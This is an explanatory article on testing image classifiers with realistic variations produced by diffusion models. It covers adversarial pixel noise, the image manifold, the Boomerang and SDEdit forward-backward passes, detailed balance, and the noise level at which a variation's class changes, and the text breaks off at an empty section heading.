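# Testing image classifiers with realistic image variations drawn from diffusion models

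## What is an on-manifold perturbation, and how does it differ from pixel noise?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "lion" or "container ship". Its developers normally judge it by its accuracy on photographs that were not in its training data. This accuracy does not measure whether the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. The classifier may give the same lion a different label if the light is slightly softer or the mane lies another way. One way to test this is to make realistic variations of a photograph with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) and run the classifier on each one. These variations are on-manifold perturbations, changes to an image that leave it looking like a natural image. Most research on the stability of classifiers has used another kind of change,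 pixel noise, and the on-manifold approach is easiest to understand as a response to it.

### Pixel noise and the usual test

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, commonly take 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Researchers usually scale the values to between 0 and 1. If x is the list for an image, a perturbation is a list δ of the same length, and the changed image is x + δ.

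Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest perturbation δ that would make a network assign an image a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every image and network they tried. The changed pictures, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. They altered assorted photographs so that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them all "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective than these crafted changes. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left 51% of the answers right, while crafted changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

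*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why tiny pixel changes can fool a classifier. The simplest classifiers multiply each pixel value by a weight and add up the results. If each of n values moves by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction favours the wrong answer, the effects add up and the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out. With 150,528 values and weights of equal size, the crafted change moves the score nearly 390 times as far as a typical random change of the same strength. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like these simple classifiers to share this weakness. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises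 the error. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known result, a panda that the network labels "gibbon" after a change too small to notice.

The usual test turns this weakness into a measurement by allowing every change up to a fixed size. Two definitions of size dominate. The L∞ size of δ is its largest single entry, ignoring signs:

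‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The L2 size is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

If a three-pixel grey image changes by (0.03, −0.04, 0), the change has an L∞ size of 0.04 and an L2 size of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

A change to a real image can be small in L∞ but large in L2, or the reverse. The standard limits for CIFAR-10, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adopts from the RobustBench leaderboard, are 8/255 (about 0.031) in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Computers store each value in an image as one of 256 brightness levels, so 8/255 means eight levels up or down. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 just meets the L∞ limit but has an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Brightening a single value by 0.5 just meets the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

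A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly both unaltered and under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, so testers run a set of strong attacks, commonly one called AutoAttack, and count the images still labelled correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this count is an upper bound, because a better attack may cause more errors. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their study had an accuracy of 94.78% on clean images and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, greatly improves robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel compared under the L∞ limit reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack.

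All of this assumes that people will see the same content in a picture if δ is small enough. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes L2, L∞ and related norms as stand-ins for human perception in most attack methods, but they are poor ones. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that shifting a whole image by one pixel looks like a subtle change but is, for most images, a large one by any of these measures. The opposite error also occurs. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change of L2 size 19. Random noise of the same L2 size left the goldfinch clearly visible, so no limit on L2 size can allow the noise while ruling out the pineapple.

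Training a classifier to resist large pixel changes can make it ignore changes that alter the correct label. One digit classifier was guaranteed to label 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 in L∞. Tramèr and colleagues edited digits by hand within that limit so that people would read a different digit, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the edited images. They also proved that a better distance measure is not an easy fix, because one that always ranks same-label images as closer than different-label images is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

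### The image manifold

A CIFAR-10 image made of 3,072 random numbers almost always looks like static. Natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, called the image manifold. A manifold is a curved surface with any number of dimensions. For example, a curled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. An ant on the sheet can move in two independent directions, and moving in the third takes it off the paper. On the image manifold, the available directions are changes that occur in the real world, such as a head turning or the lighting changing. There seem to be few of these directions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 20 dimensions for the natural images of a single class, in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though they caution that such estimates are too low when the sample is limited.

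A small change δ at any point x on the manifold is the sum of an along-manifold part and an off-manifold part, as defined in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022). The along-manifold part lies in the tangent space at x, which contains the directions that run along the manifold there, and the off-manifold part lies in the normal space, which contains the directions at right angles to all of them. By Pythagoras, the squared L2 sizes of the two parts add up to the squared L2 size of δ.

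If the manifold has d dimensions and the pixel space has D, random noise of equal strength in every direction has, on average, a share d/D of its squared size along the manifold. For d = 20 and D = 3,072, that share is 0.65%. Even if the true dimension were ten times the estimate, more than 93% of the squared size would be off the manifold. Random pixel noise is therefore almost entirely an off-manifold perturbation, a change that produces an image unlike any natural one. This calculation need not hold for crafted noise, which is not random, but Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that crafted noise is also nearly perpendicular to the manifold for images of printed and handwritten characters.

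*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) shows what the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a perturbation look like. The paper approximates the manifold with an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that code. It then attacks a classifier with a handwritten "8" and splits the crafted noise into the two parts. The off-manifold part is large and has no readable pattern, while the on-manifold part is small and visibly begins to open the two loops of the 8, as if turning it into a "2".

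The directions can also come directly from the data. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) collect the 500 nearest neighbours of an image, find the directions in which these neighbours differ most, and draw noise in proportion to those differences. Their procedure guarantees a prediction within a region around the image. For a smile detector at noise setting 0.5, it certified correct answers on 92% of test faces with this noise, against 45% with noise spread equally over all pixel directions. Part of that gap arises because the neighbour-based noise is weaker, since its setting multiplies the neighbours' own variation rather than the full pixel scale.

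Tangent directions work only for small steps because the manifold curves. For example, averaging two photographs of a dog in different poses produces a double exposure, which is not a natural image. Larger changes have to follow the curve, which requires an image generator.

An on-manifold change can be large in pixel terms, since the one-pixel shift lies on the manifold whatever its L2 size. It can also change the correct label, because a path along the manifold can lead from a "5" to a "6". Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image that the classifier gets wrong although the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Nobody has access to that distribution, so in practice testers rely on a person's judgement instead. They look for variations that change the classifier's prediction but not the person's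 label, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x) while h(x′) = h(x), where f is the classifier, h is the person's label, x is the original image and x′ is the variation. The person may well notice that the two images differ. The change only has to be what Gilmer and colleagues call "content-preserving", which is a looser requirement than being indistinguishable.

Robustness to pixel noise does not show that a classifier handles realistic image variations as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four ImageNet classifiers with high robust accuracy and used an image generator to find pictures that two of them confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual answers about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched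 them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' rate of about half is largely a result of the design, because whenever two classifiers split over two labels, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues sought out contentious pictures, some of which did not look natural, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a classifier errs on images close to an ordinary photograph.

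### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model is a generator that learns to undo noise. It starts from a procedure with no learning in it, the forward process, which ruins an image in T small steps (1,000 is a common number). Each step shrinks the image values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, that is, independent random numbers from a bell curve:

x_t = √(1−β_t)·x_{t−1} + √β_t·ε_t

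The designer fixes the small numbers β_t in advance, and ε_t is fresh noise with variance 1. There is no need to go through the steps one by one. After two steps the original has shrunk by the factor √((1−β₁)(1−β₂)), and the noise has variance (1−β₂)β₁ + β₂, which equals 1 − (1−β₁)(1−β₂). The pattern continues for any number of steps, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out. With α for the product of all the factors (1−β) up to step t, a single formula leads from the original x_0 to any noise level:

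x_t = √α·x_0 + √(1−α)·ε

α is the signal share. At α = 0.64, the original image keeps 0.8 of its contrast and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. At α = 0.04, the contrast falls to 0.2 and the noise rises to 0.98, leaving little of the picture. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses ᾱ for this product, while *Boomerang* (Luzi, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) uses α.

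The learning lies in the way back. During training, the developer takes an image, picks a step t at random, noises the image with the formula, and gives the result to a network that has to estimate the noise ε. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the network a "noise detective". An estimate of the noise, ε̂, is also an estimate of the clean image, since the formula can be turned round:

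x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−α)·ε̂) / √α

At low noise this estimate is sharp. At high noise many different clean images could lie behind the same x_t, and the best single guess is a blurred average of them. The generator therefore does not jump to x̂_0. It takes one small step back, using the estimate to remove a little of the noise, and adds a small amount of new random noise:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1−α_t)·ε̂) / √(1−β_t) + η

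Here α_t is the signal share at step t and η is the new noise, which the last step leaves out. The network then makes a new estimate, and the process repeats down to step 0. Because the added noise is random, two runs from the same starting point produce different images. To generate an entirely new image, one starts at step T with pure noise. The Boomerang method instead starts from a partly noised photograph to produce a variation of it.

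The geometry of the manifold suggests why adding noise to an image and then denoising it with a diffusion model yields on-manifold changes. Nearly all the added noise points off the manifold, and the network has learned from natural images to remove it. The network cannot recover details that the noise has destroyed, so the reverse steps replace them with plausible new ones. An ideal model would return an image on the manifold, but a real one has learned only an approximation of the manifold, and its output may contain artifacts not found in photographs.

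The diffusion models described so far add noise to the pixels and are called pixel-space diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines a latent diffusion model as one that runs both the forward and the reverse process on the codes of a ready-made autoencoder. Stable Diffusion is the best-known example. The encoder turns the photograph into a code z_0, the same formula gives z_t = √α·z_0 + √(1−α)·ε, and after the reverse steps the decoder turns the cleaned code into a picture. Because the code is a shorter list of numbers than the pixels, this saves a great deal of computation. However, the autoencoder loses some fine detail even when no noise is added, and the classifier being tested may react to that loss alone. A given α may also produce a different visible change in a latent model than in a pixel-space one.

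### Realistic variations before diffusion models

Researchers made on-manifold changes long before they had diffusion models, at first with transformations they could write as formulas. The ManiFool algorithm of Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, uses geometric transformations such as rotations and changes of perspective. All the transformed versions of one image form a small manifold. At each step the algorithm computes the pixel change that would most weaken the classifier's answer, keeps only the part that lies along this manifold, and moves the image that way. In one case a transformation too slight to see changed AlexNet's answer from "sorrel", a type of horse, to "basset", a type of dog. Ameta, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, similarly treat mild blur and mild compression as changes that keep a real photograph close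 to the manifold. The results are believable, but these methods are limited to changes that a formula can describe, and no simple formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes models of natural variation that can make such changes, written G(x, δ), where δ is a setting for something like the weather instead of pixel noise.

Variational autoencoders, which are trained so that neighbouring codes give similar images, offer a wider range of changes. Stutz and colleagues used a hybrid of this type. They encoded an image, searched for a small shift of the code that would mislead the classifier, and decoded the result. They used a separate model for each class so that the changed image would keep its label. The changes were meaningful to a human viewer. For example, a handwritten "8" lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar.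 On photographs of faces, reduced to 56 × 48 pixels, the quality of the generator visibly limited the results.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, gave sharper pictures. A GAN's generator turns a random code into an image, and it learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. This works for a study like that of Reznik and colleagues, who searched the codes of BigGAN without starting from a particular photograph. Varying a given photograph is harder, because the generator runs only from code to image. The tester must first find a code that reproduces the photograph, a step known as inversion, and Luzi and colleagues describe choosing a good inversion method as a difficult and open problem. If the best code gives a slightly different dog, the picture has changed before the tester applies the intended variation. Variational autoencoders and normalizing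 flows avoid this search because they also turn images into codes, but Luzi and colleagues did not use them in 2022 because their images fell short of the best. A diffusion model needs no inversion for this purpose, since the tester can apply the noising formula directly to any image.

Whichever generator they use, testers need to measure how far a variation is from its original and how realistic a set of variations is. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between two images using neural-network features, and is designed to match human judgements of similarity. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) uses the statistics of such features to measure the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

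## How does a diffusion model draw a close variation of a given image?

A forward-backward pass adds noise to a photograph, stopping before it becomes pure noise, and then runs a diffusion model's reverse steps until a clean image remains. Some researchers call the pass a U-turn, after *U-Turn Diffusion* (Behjoo and Chertkov, 2023). Luzi and colleagues named their version Boomerang because the image moves towards pure noise and then comes back near its starting point.

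### The Boomerang algorithm

To run Boomerang, a tester needs a photograph x_0, a diffusion model that somebody has already trained, and the model's fixed list of β values. The only setting to choose is t_Boom, the step at which the noising stops. The algorithm of Luzi and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Draw Gaussian noise ε for every pixel value.
2. Jump straight to step t_Boom with the noising formula, x_t = √α·x_0 + √(1−α)·ε.
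3. Give the noisy image and its step number t to the network, and use the network's noise estimate to compute a slightly cleaner image.
4. Add a little fresh noise η to get x_{t−1}. At t = 1, leave the noise out.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 until t reaches 0, and return the result, x′.

The fresh noise in line 4 has variance β_t·(1−α_{t−1})/(1−α_t), which is a little less than β_t. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* compares this variance with β_t and finds that both give similar results. The larger variance, β_t, is best if the data are standard Gaussian noise, and the smaller is best if the data consist of a single image. Real photographs fall between these extremes.

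Almost all the computation is in the reverse steps, because each one runs the network, while the jump in line 2 is a single sum. A pass therefore takes about t_Boom/T of the time needed to generate an image from pure noise. If the model has 1,000 steps and the tester stops at step 100, each variation takes about a tenth of that time. Faster samplers reduce the time further. One model that Luzi and colleagues used condenses 1,000 steps into 100, and they ran 40 of them.

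If t_Boom equals T, the noising erases the photograph completely, and the pass amounts to ordinary image generation. Below T, the amount of noise depends on both the step number and the β values, which differ between models. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, so α is about 0.90 at step 100 and about 0.08 at step 500.

Boomerang also works with latent diffusion models. Luzi and colleagues demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion by adding noise to a picture up to steps 200, 500, 700 and 800 of 1,000. The results differed more from the original at higher steps. Stable Diffusion also takes a text prompt, in this case "person", which influences the variation too. If a tester names the photograph's class in the prompt, the variation is more likely to keep that class.

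### Why more noise gives more varied images

Luzi and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a higher t_Boom gives more varied results. Once the photograph has become the noisy image x_t, the reverse steps have to pick a clean image that could lie behind it. The probability of picking a candidate x′ is proportional to a product of two factors:

p(x′ | x_t) ∝ q(x_t | x′) · p(x′)

The first factor measures how likely it is that noising x′ would have produced x_t. By the noising formula it is a Gaussian with variance 1 − α:

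q(x_t | x′) ∝ exp(−‖x_t − √α·x′‖² / (2(1−α)))

The second factor, p(x′), is the probability density of natural images, which is close to zero for anything that does not look like a photograph. The first factor favours candidates near x_t/√α and treats all pixel directions alike, so on its own it would allow added static as readily as a turned head. Multiplying by p(x′) rules out the static and leaves natural images near that point. Every further noising step raises 1 − α, which widens the Gaussian and allows more distant candidates.

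The last factor is p(x′) in the 2022 version of the paper by Luzi and colleagues, but the density of the original image in the 2023 version. Taken literally, the later factor would be the same for every candidate and exclude none of them, so the earlier form is the one to use.

The argument starts from the noisy image, whereas a tester cares about the distance from the original photograph. Dividing the noising formula by √α gives

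x_t/√α = x_0 + √((1−α)/α)·ε

The model therefore draws from a neighbourhood centred on a randomly displaced copy of the photograph. As a function of the candidate x′, the Gaussian has the same standard deviation as the displacement, √((1−α)/α), which is 0.10 at α = 0.99, 0.33 at α = 0.9 and 1 at α = 0.5. Both the displacement of the centre and the choice of a candidate around it are random, and both vary more as the noise increases.

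Bayes' rule gives a trend but doesn't guarantee how close a variation will be to its original. That distance also depends on which natural images are nearby, and their distribution p(x′) is unknown. The argument also assumes that the network reverses the noising correctly at every step. Even then, a variation may not keep the original's label, because a large enough neighbourhood of a dog image contains pictures of other animals.

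### What Luzi and colleagues used it for

The paper applies Boomerang to anonymisation, data augmentation and image enhancement, but does not test the robustness of classifiers. To anonymise photographs of faces, Luzi and colleagues replaced each one with a variation, then used two face-recognition networks to check whether the pair showed the same person. As t_Boom rose, the share of pairs that the networks classified as different people approached 100%. They also trained classifiers on variations alone. On ImageNet, such a classifier reached 57.8% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the real photographs and 39.8% for one trained on images from a GAN.

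Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images to give a classifier more variety to learn from. Training on a random mixture of photographs and their variations raised accuracy from 62.7% to 63.6% on CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), from 66.6% to 70.5% on a 200-class part of ImageNet, and from 63.3% to 64.4% on all of ImageNet. Adding new generated images instead of variations did not raise accuracy on any of the three.

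To enhance a low-resolution picture, Luzi and colleagues enlarged it by simple interpolation and then used a pass to add plausible detail. This worked with a pixel-space model, but with Stable Diffusion little detail appeared until t_Boom was so high that the result no longer resembled the true picture. They attribute the difference to Stable Diffusion adding noise to the code rather than to the pixels.

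All these accuracies were measured on ordinary test photographs, and the paper never compares a classifier's predictions on a photograph and its variation. The training results still give a tester indirect evidence about whether variations match their labels. Each variation was used in training with its original's label, and accuracy would probably have dropped if many variations had shown something else. Luzi and colleagues ran these passes over 25% to 40% of the steps to make the variations visibly different, so a test of small changes needs less noise.

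### Earlier forward-backward passes

Two experiments in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* anticipate Boomerang, one starting from photographs and the other from pure noise. In the second, Ho, Jain and Abbeel ran the reverse process part of the way, then split it into several continuations with different random noise. When they split it at the very start, the resulting faces differed greatly. When they split it later, for example with 750 of the 1,000 steps left, the faces shared gender, hair colour, pose and expression, although a person sees only noise in the image at that point. If the model is accurate, a partly denoised image is statistically the same as a photograph noised to the same level, so the finding should also hold for variations of real pictures.

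In their experiment with photographs, Ho and colleagues blended faces by adding noise to two portraits up to step 500, mixing the noisy images in various proportions, and denoising the mixtures. They also denoised each portrait without mixing, which completed a true forward-backward pass. They describe these reconstructions as high-quality but report no measure of how close each one is to its original.

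Meng, He and colleagues (2021) developed SDEdit, a method for turning rough pictures into realistic ones. The user supplies a "guide", such as a painting made of a few coloured strokes. SDEdit adds enough noise to hide the strokes, then runs a diffusion model backwards from the noisy image. Its setting t_0, which runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (full noise), has the same role as t_Boom/T. For the kind of diffusion model that Boomerang uses, SDEdit also makes the same one-step jump.

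Luzi and colleagues call SDEdit the closest method to their own, Boomerang, but fundamentally different. They write that SDEdit "executes the complete forward and reverse process with an altered noise schedule", while Boomerang runs only part of the process and so needs less computation. This contradicts the SDEdit paper, in which Meng and colleagues present starting from an intermediate noise level as their central idea. For stroke paintings they used t_0 = 0.5 and 500 denoising steps, which is half the steps, and half the computation, of a full run of a 1,000-step model.

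The misreading may come from another setting that Meng and colleagues used. For some editing tasks, they took 1,000 smaller steps from t_0 = 0.45, which requires as much computation as generating a whole image with a 1,000-step model, but they still added noise only up to 0.45.

SDEdit can start from an untouched photograph, although Luzi and colleagues also write that it cannot sample near a natural image because it requires a sketch. Many of its guide images were real photographs on which a user had painted strokes or pasted patches, and the algorithm does not require those edits. Without them, the procedure is Boomerang with slightly more fresh noise in the reverse steps. Many people can already run it with Stable Diffusion's img2img function, which Meng and colleagues (2022) describe on their code page as an application of SDEdit.

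A stroke painting lies far from the image manifold, so a pass with little noise produces something that still looks like a painting. Meng and colleagues found that t_0 between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable guides, and that lower values kept the result faithful to the guide but made it less realistic. Unlike a stroke painting, a photograph is already on the manifold, so a tester can use as little noise as the test requires without losing realism, provided the model is good.

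### Detailed balance

For an ideal model, starting from natural images also gives a statistical guarantee. Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, prove it in a few lines. Let P(x) be the probability density of natural images, and let U(x → x′) be the density with which a pass turns x into x′. The pass can go through any noisy image x_t, so U adds up all the routes:

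U(x → x′) = ∫ q(x_t | x) · p(x′ | x_t) dx_t

If the model is exact, Bayes' rule gives p(x′ | x_t) = q(x_t | x′)·P(x′)/p(x_t), where p(x_t) is the overall density of noisy images at that level. Substituting this and multiplying by P(x) gives

P(x)·U(x → x′) = ∫ q(x_t | x)·q(x_t | x′)·P(x)·P(x′) / p(x_t) dx_t

Exchanging x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The left-hand side must have the same symmetry:

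P(x)·U(x → x′) = P(x′)·U(x′ → x)

This property is called detailed balance. If a tester draws natural images at random and makes one variation of each, the step from x to x′ occurs exactly as often as the step from x′ to x. Summing both sides over all originals x leaves P(x′) on the right, because the probabilities of all possible variations of x′ sum to 1. The variations therefore follow the same distribution as natural images.

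Suppose that 90% of the photographs show dogs and 10% show wolves, and that 1% of the variations of dogs show wolves. Then 0.9% of all passes lead from dog to wolf, and another 0.9% must lead from wolf to dog to keep the proportions the same. Since only 10% of the photographs show wolves, 9% of their variations must show dogs. A pass is more likely to change a rare kind of picture into a common one than the reverse, which matters for flip rates on random variations.

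The guarantee covers the whole collection of variations. The variations of one photograph cluster around it and do not represent natural images in general. An image counts as natural only if it fits P, the distribution of the data that the model learned, so a photograph from a very different source, such as a microscope, does not count. With a text prompt, P becomes the distribution of images that match the prompt, and the balance holds only among those images.

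No real model is exact, and the proof includes no estimate of how much a small error matters. For a latent model, the proof applies only to the latent codes, and the autoencoder adds further error when it encodes and decodes the image.

Some samplers omit the fresh noise, which makes the reverse process deterministic. According to a footnote in *U-Turn Diffusion*, these samplers still produce the correct overall distribution of images at each noise level but break detailed balance. A tester who relies on the symmetry between originals and variations should therefore keep the reverse steps random, as Boomerang does.

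### A worked example on a line

We can calculate a pass exactly for a toy dataset. Suppose each "image" has only two pixel values and the second is always 0, so the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane. The first value follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The line represents the image manifold, and points above or below it are off the manifold.

Take a point at position x on the line. Noising moves it to

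(√α·x + √(1−α)·ε₁, √(1−α)·ε₂)

Every possible original has a second value of 0, so an exact model sets the second value back to 0 and the off-line noise disappears completely. Along the line the model cannot tell signal from noise with certainty. Write y for the noisy first value. For standard normal data, Bayes' rule gives the clean positions that could lie behind y a normal distribution with mean √α·y and variance 1 − α. The model draws one of them:

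x′ = √α·y + √(1−α)·ζ₁

Inserting y = √α·x + √(1−α)·ε₁ gives

x′ = α·x + √(α(1−α))·ε₁ + √(1−α)·ζ₁

The two noise terms are independent, so their variances add up to α(1−α) + (1−α) = 1 − α². With ζ for a single standard normal number, the whole pass reduces to

x′ = α·x + √(1−α²)·ζ

At α = 0.99 the noise term has a standard deviation of 0.141, and a point at x = 2 ends up at about 1.98 ± 0.14. At α = 0.9 the standard deviation is 0.436, and the same point ends up at about 1.80 ± 0.44.

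If x has variance 1, then x′ has variance α² + (1 − α²) = 1, so the variations follow the same distribution as the originals, which agrees with the guarantee of Kang and colleagues. The formula also shows a pull towards the centre, where data are more common. For the point at 2, this pull is very small when α = 0.99, but it is a tenth of the distance to the centre when α = 0.9. In real images, a similar pull would make unusual features a little more ordinary.

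At α = 0.99, the noising adds noise with a spread of only 0.1 in each direction, yet the variation along the line has a spread of 0.141. Denoising does not remove the noise along the line, and it adds a second random draw with the same spread, which raises the total spread by a factor of almost √2. A deterministic reverse process would skip that draw and, for this dataset, return x′ = √α·x + √(1−α)·ε₁, with a spread of 0.1.

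The calculation extends to a flat manifold with d directions in a space of D pixel values. On average, the added noise has a squared L2 size of D(1−α), and the squared L2 distance between the variation and its original is 2d(1−α). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, with 20 directions and α = 0.99, the noise has an L2 size of about 5.5 and the variation is about 0.63 from the original. The second figure is only a rough guide, because the real image manifold is curved and may well have more than 20 dimensions. Still, the calculation shows why a pass can add a lot of noise and return a similar image.

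### Repeated passes

A tester can feed a variation back into the model for another pass. Meng and colleagues built such repeats into SDEdit. They found that one to three passes worked reasonably well, and that more repeats gave more realistic images but took more computation. Luzi and colleagues call a series of low-noise passes a cascade. They recommend it for enhancement because the results of a single high-noise pass vary widely between runs.

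On the line, a cascade offers no such advantage. Each pass multiplies the remaining signal by α, so n passes are equivalent to one pass at a signal share of αⁿ. Ten passes at α = 0.99 give 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 and a spread of 0.427, nearly the same as one pass at 0.9. The cascade also takes more computation. With the β values of *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, α falls to 0.99 at about step 27 and to 0.9 at about step 98, so the cascade needs about 270 network runs, compared with about 98 for the single pass. Any benefit of a cascade must come from features of real images that the line lacks, or from the imperfections of real models.

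The evidence from image enhancement is mixed. Luzi and colleagues enlarged low-resolution faces and compared the results with the true high-resolution photographs. The cascade had the best FID of their methods, at 4.47, compared with 5.10 to 8.93 for single passes. Its LPIPS distance from the true photographs was 0.351, slightly worse than the best single pass at 0.338. They state the opposite on both measures in their commentary, but these figures come from their table. A person also chose the number of passes by looking at the results, which favours the cascade.

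Kang and colleagues ran much longer chains of 100 passes on 20 ImageNet photographs, noising the image each time to step 100, 400 or 800 of 1,000. After every pass they fed the image to the classifier ConvNeXt and compared its internal activations with those for the original photograph. With passes to step 100, activations in the early layers, which capture fine features such as edges, soon diverged from those for the original. Activations in the deep layers, which capture what the picture shows, stayed similar for much longer. At step 800, the deep layers instead changed slightly faster than the early ones. Chains with little noise per pass therefore replace detail first and content later, which suits a tester who wants the label to stay the same.

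Kang and colleagues link the slow change of content to gaps in the data. They show the effect in an artificial language with strict rules, where a minimal pass erases one symbol and fills it in again. If the rules allow few sentences, the valid ones fall into separate groups, and no single-symbol change leads from one group to another. Repeated minimal passes therefore never leave the group where they began, but a pass that erases more symbols can. If natural images have similar gaps, repeating a gentle pass will never reach some of the variations that one stronger pass can produce.

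The image results are consistent with gaps but do not prove them, because slow change can also occur on an unbroken line if the data are widely spread. For data with standard deviation s, one pass multiplies the distance from the centre by αs²/(αs² + 1 − α). With α = 0.9, about 64% of the original distance remains after 100 passes if s = 5, but almost none remains if s = 1.

Long chains also accumulate the model's errors. Each pass starts from the output of the one before, so a systematic error enters again every time. Suppose that on the line the model shifts each result by a small amount b. After n passes the total shift is

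b·(1 − αⁿ)/(1 − α)

For b = 0.01 and α = 0.99, the shift is 0.096 after ten passes and approaches 1 as the passes continue. At α = 0.9, the same error per pass levels off at 0.1, because the stronger pull towards the centre removes more of the accumulated shift each time. A constant error can therefore build up furthest when the passes use the least noise. An error that shrinks along with the noise would build up less.

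In one of Luzi and colleagues' cascades, a face looked best after six passes, and by the eighth the model had begun to remove details such as the teeth. Another picture was still improving at the eighth pass. Kang and colleagues measured the decline in quality for text, using a diffusion model that hides words and fills them in again. In passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), quality fell sharply once the passes had replaced about 300 tokens in total, and the text eventually became nonsense. They did not measure the decline for images. A tester who uses a cascade therefore has to check the pictures after each pass, since the accumulated damage may change the classifier's answer.

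## How much noise can be added before the image shows something else?

With a little noise, a forward-backward pass on a photograph of a leopard returns the same leopard with slightly different eyes, but with much more noise it may return a wolf or a butterfly. Variations used to test a classifier must keep the original label, so testers have to know roughly how much noise they can add before the photograph's class changes.

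### A sudden change of class

*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) measured this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. The diffusion model had 1,000 steps and took no class label or prompt that could steer the variations towards the original class. The researchers added noise to each photograph up to many different steps t, and the model then removed it to produce the variations. They classified the photographs and their variations with ConvNeXt, whose top five predictions include the right label for 96.9% of ImageNet photographs.

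ConvNeXt processes an image in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Early layers respond to small local features, and the final layer gives one score per class, known as a logit. For each layer, Sclocchi and colleagues compared the activations a for the photograph with the activations b for the variation by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖₂·‖b‖₂)

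The similarity is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Every activation was first standardised using its mean and standard deviation over 50,000 photographs, because activations that are large for every picture would otherwise make all pictures seem alike.

At low noise, the early layers changed first, and their similarity fell smoothly as t rose. The logits stayed similar for longer, then dropped sharply in similarity near T/2. Around that point the order of the layers reversed, and the early layers became the most similar. The pictures suggest that this happens because the diffusion model reuses small features of the old image in the new one. One dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and one car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the headlights.

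Many variations may show a different class at noise levels well below the sharp drop near T/2. The drop is in the peak of the distribution of similarities, meaning the most common value, which Sclocchi and colleagues reported at each step. Suppose that variations with the original class have similarities near 0.9 and the others near 0.1. If the share of changed images rises gradually from 30% to 70%, the peak still jumps from 0.9 to 0.1 once they outnumber the rest.

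### Why there is a threshold

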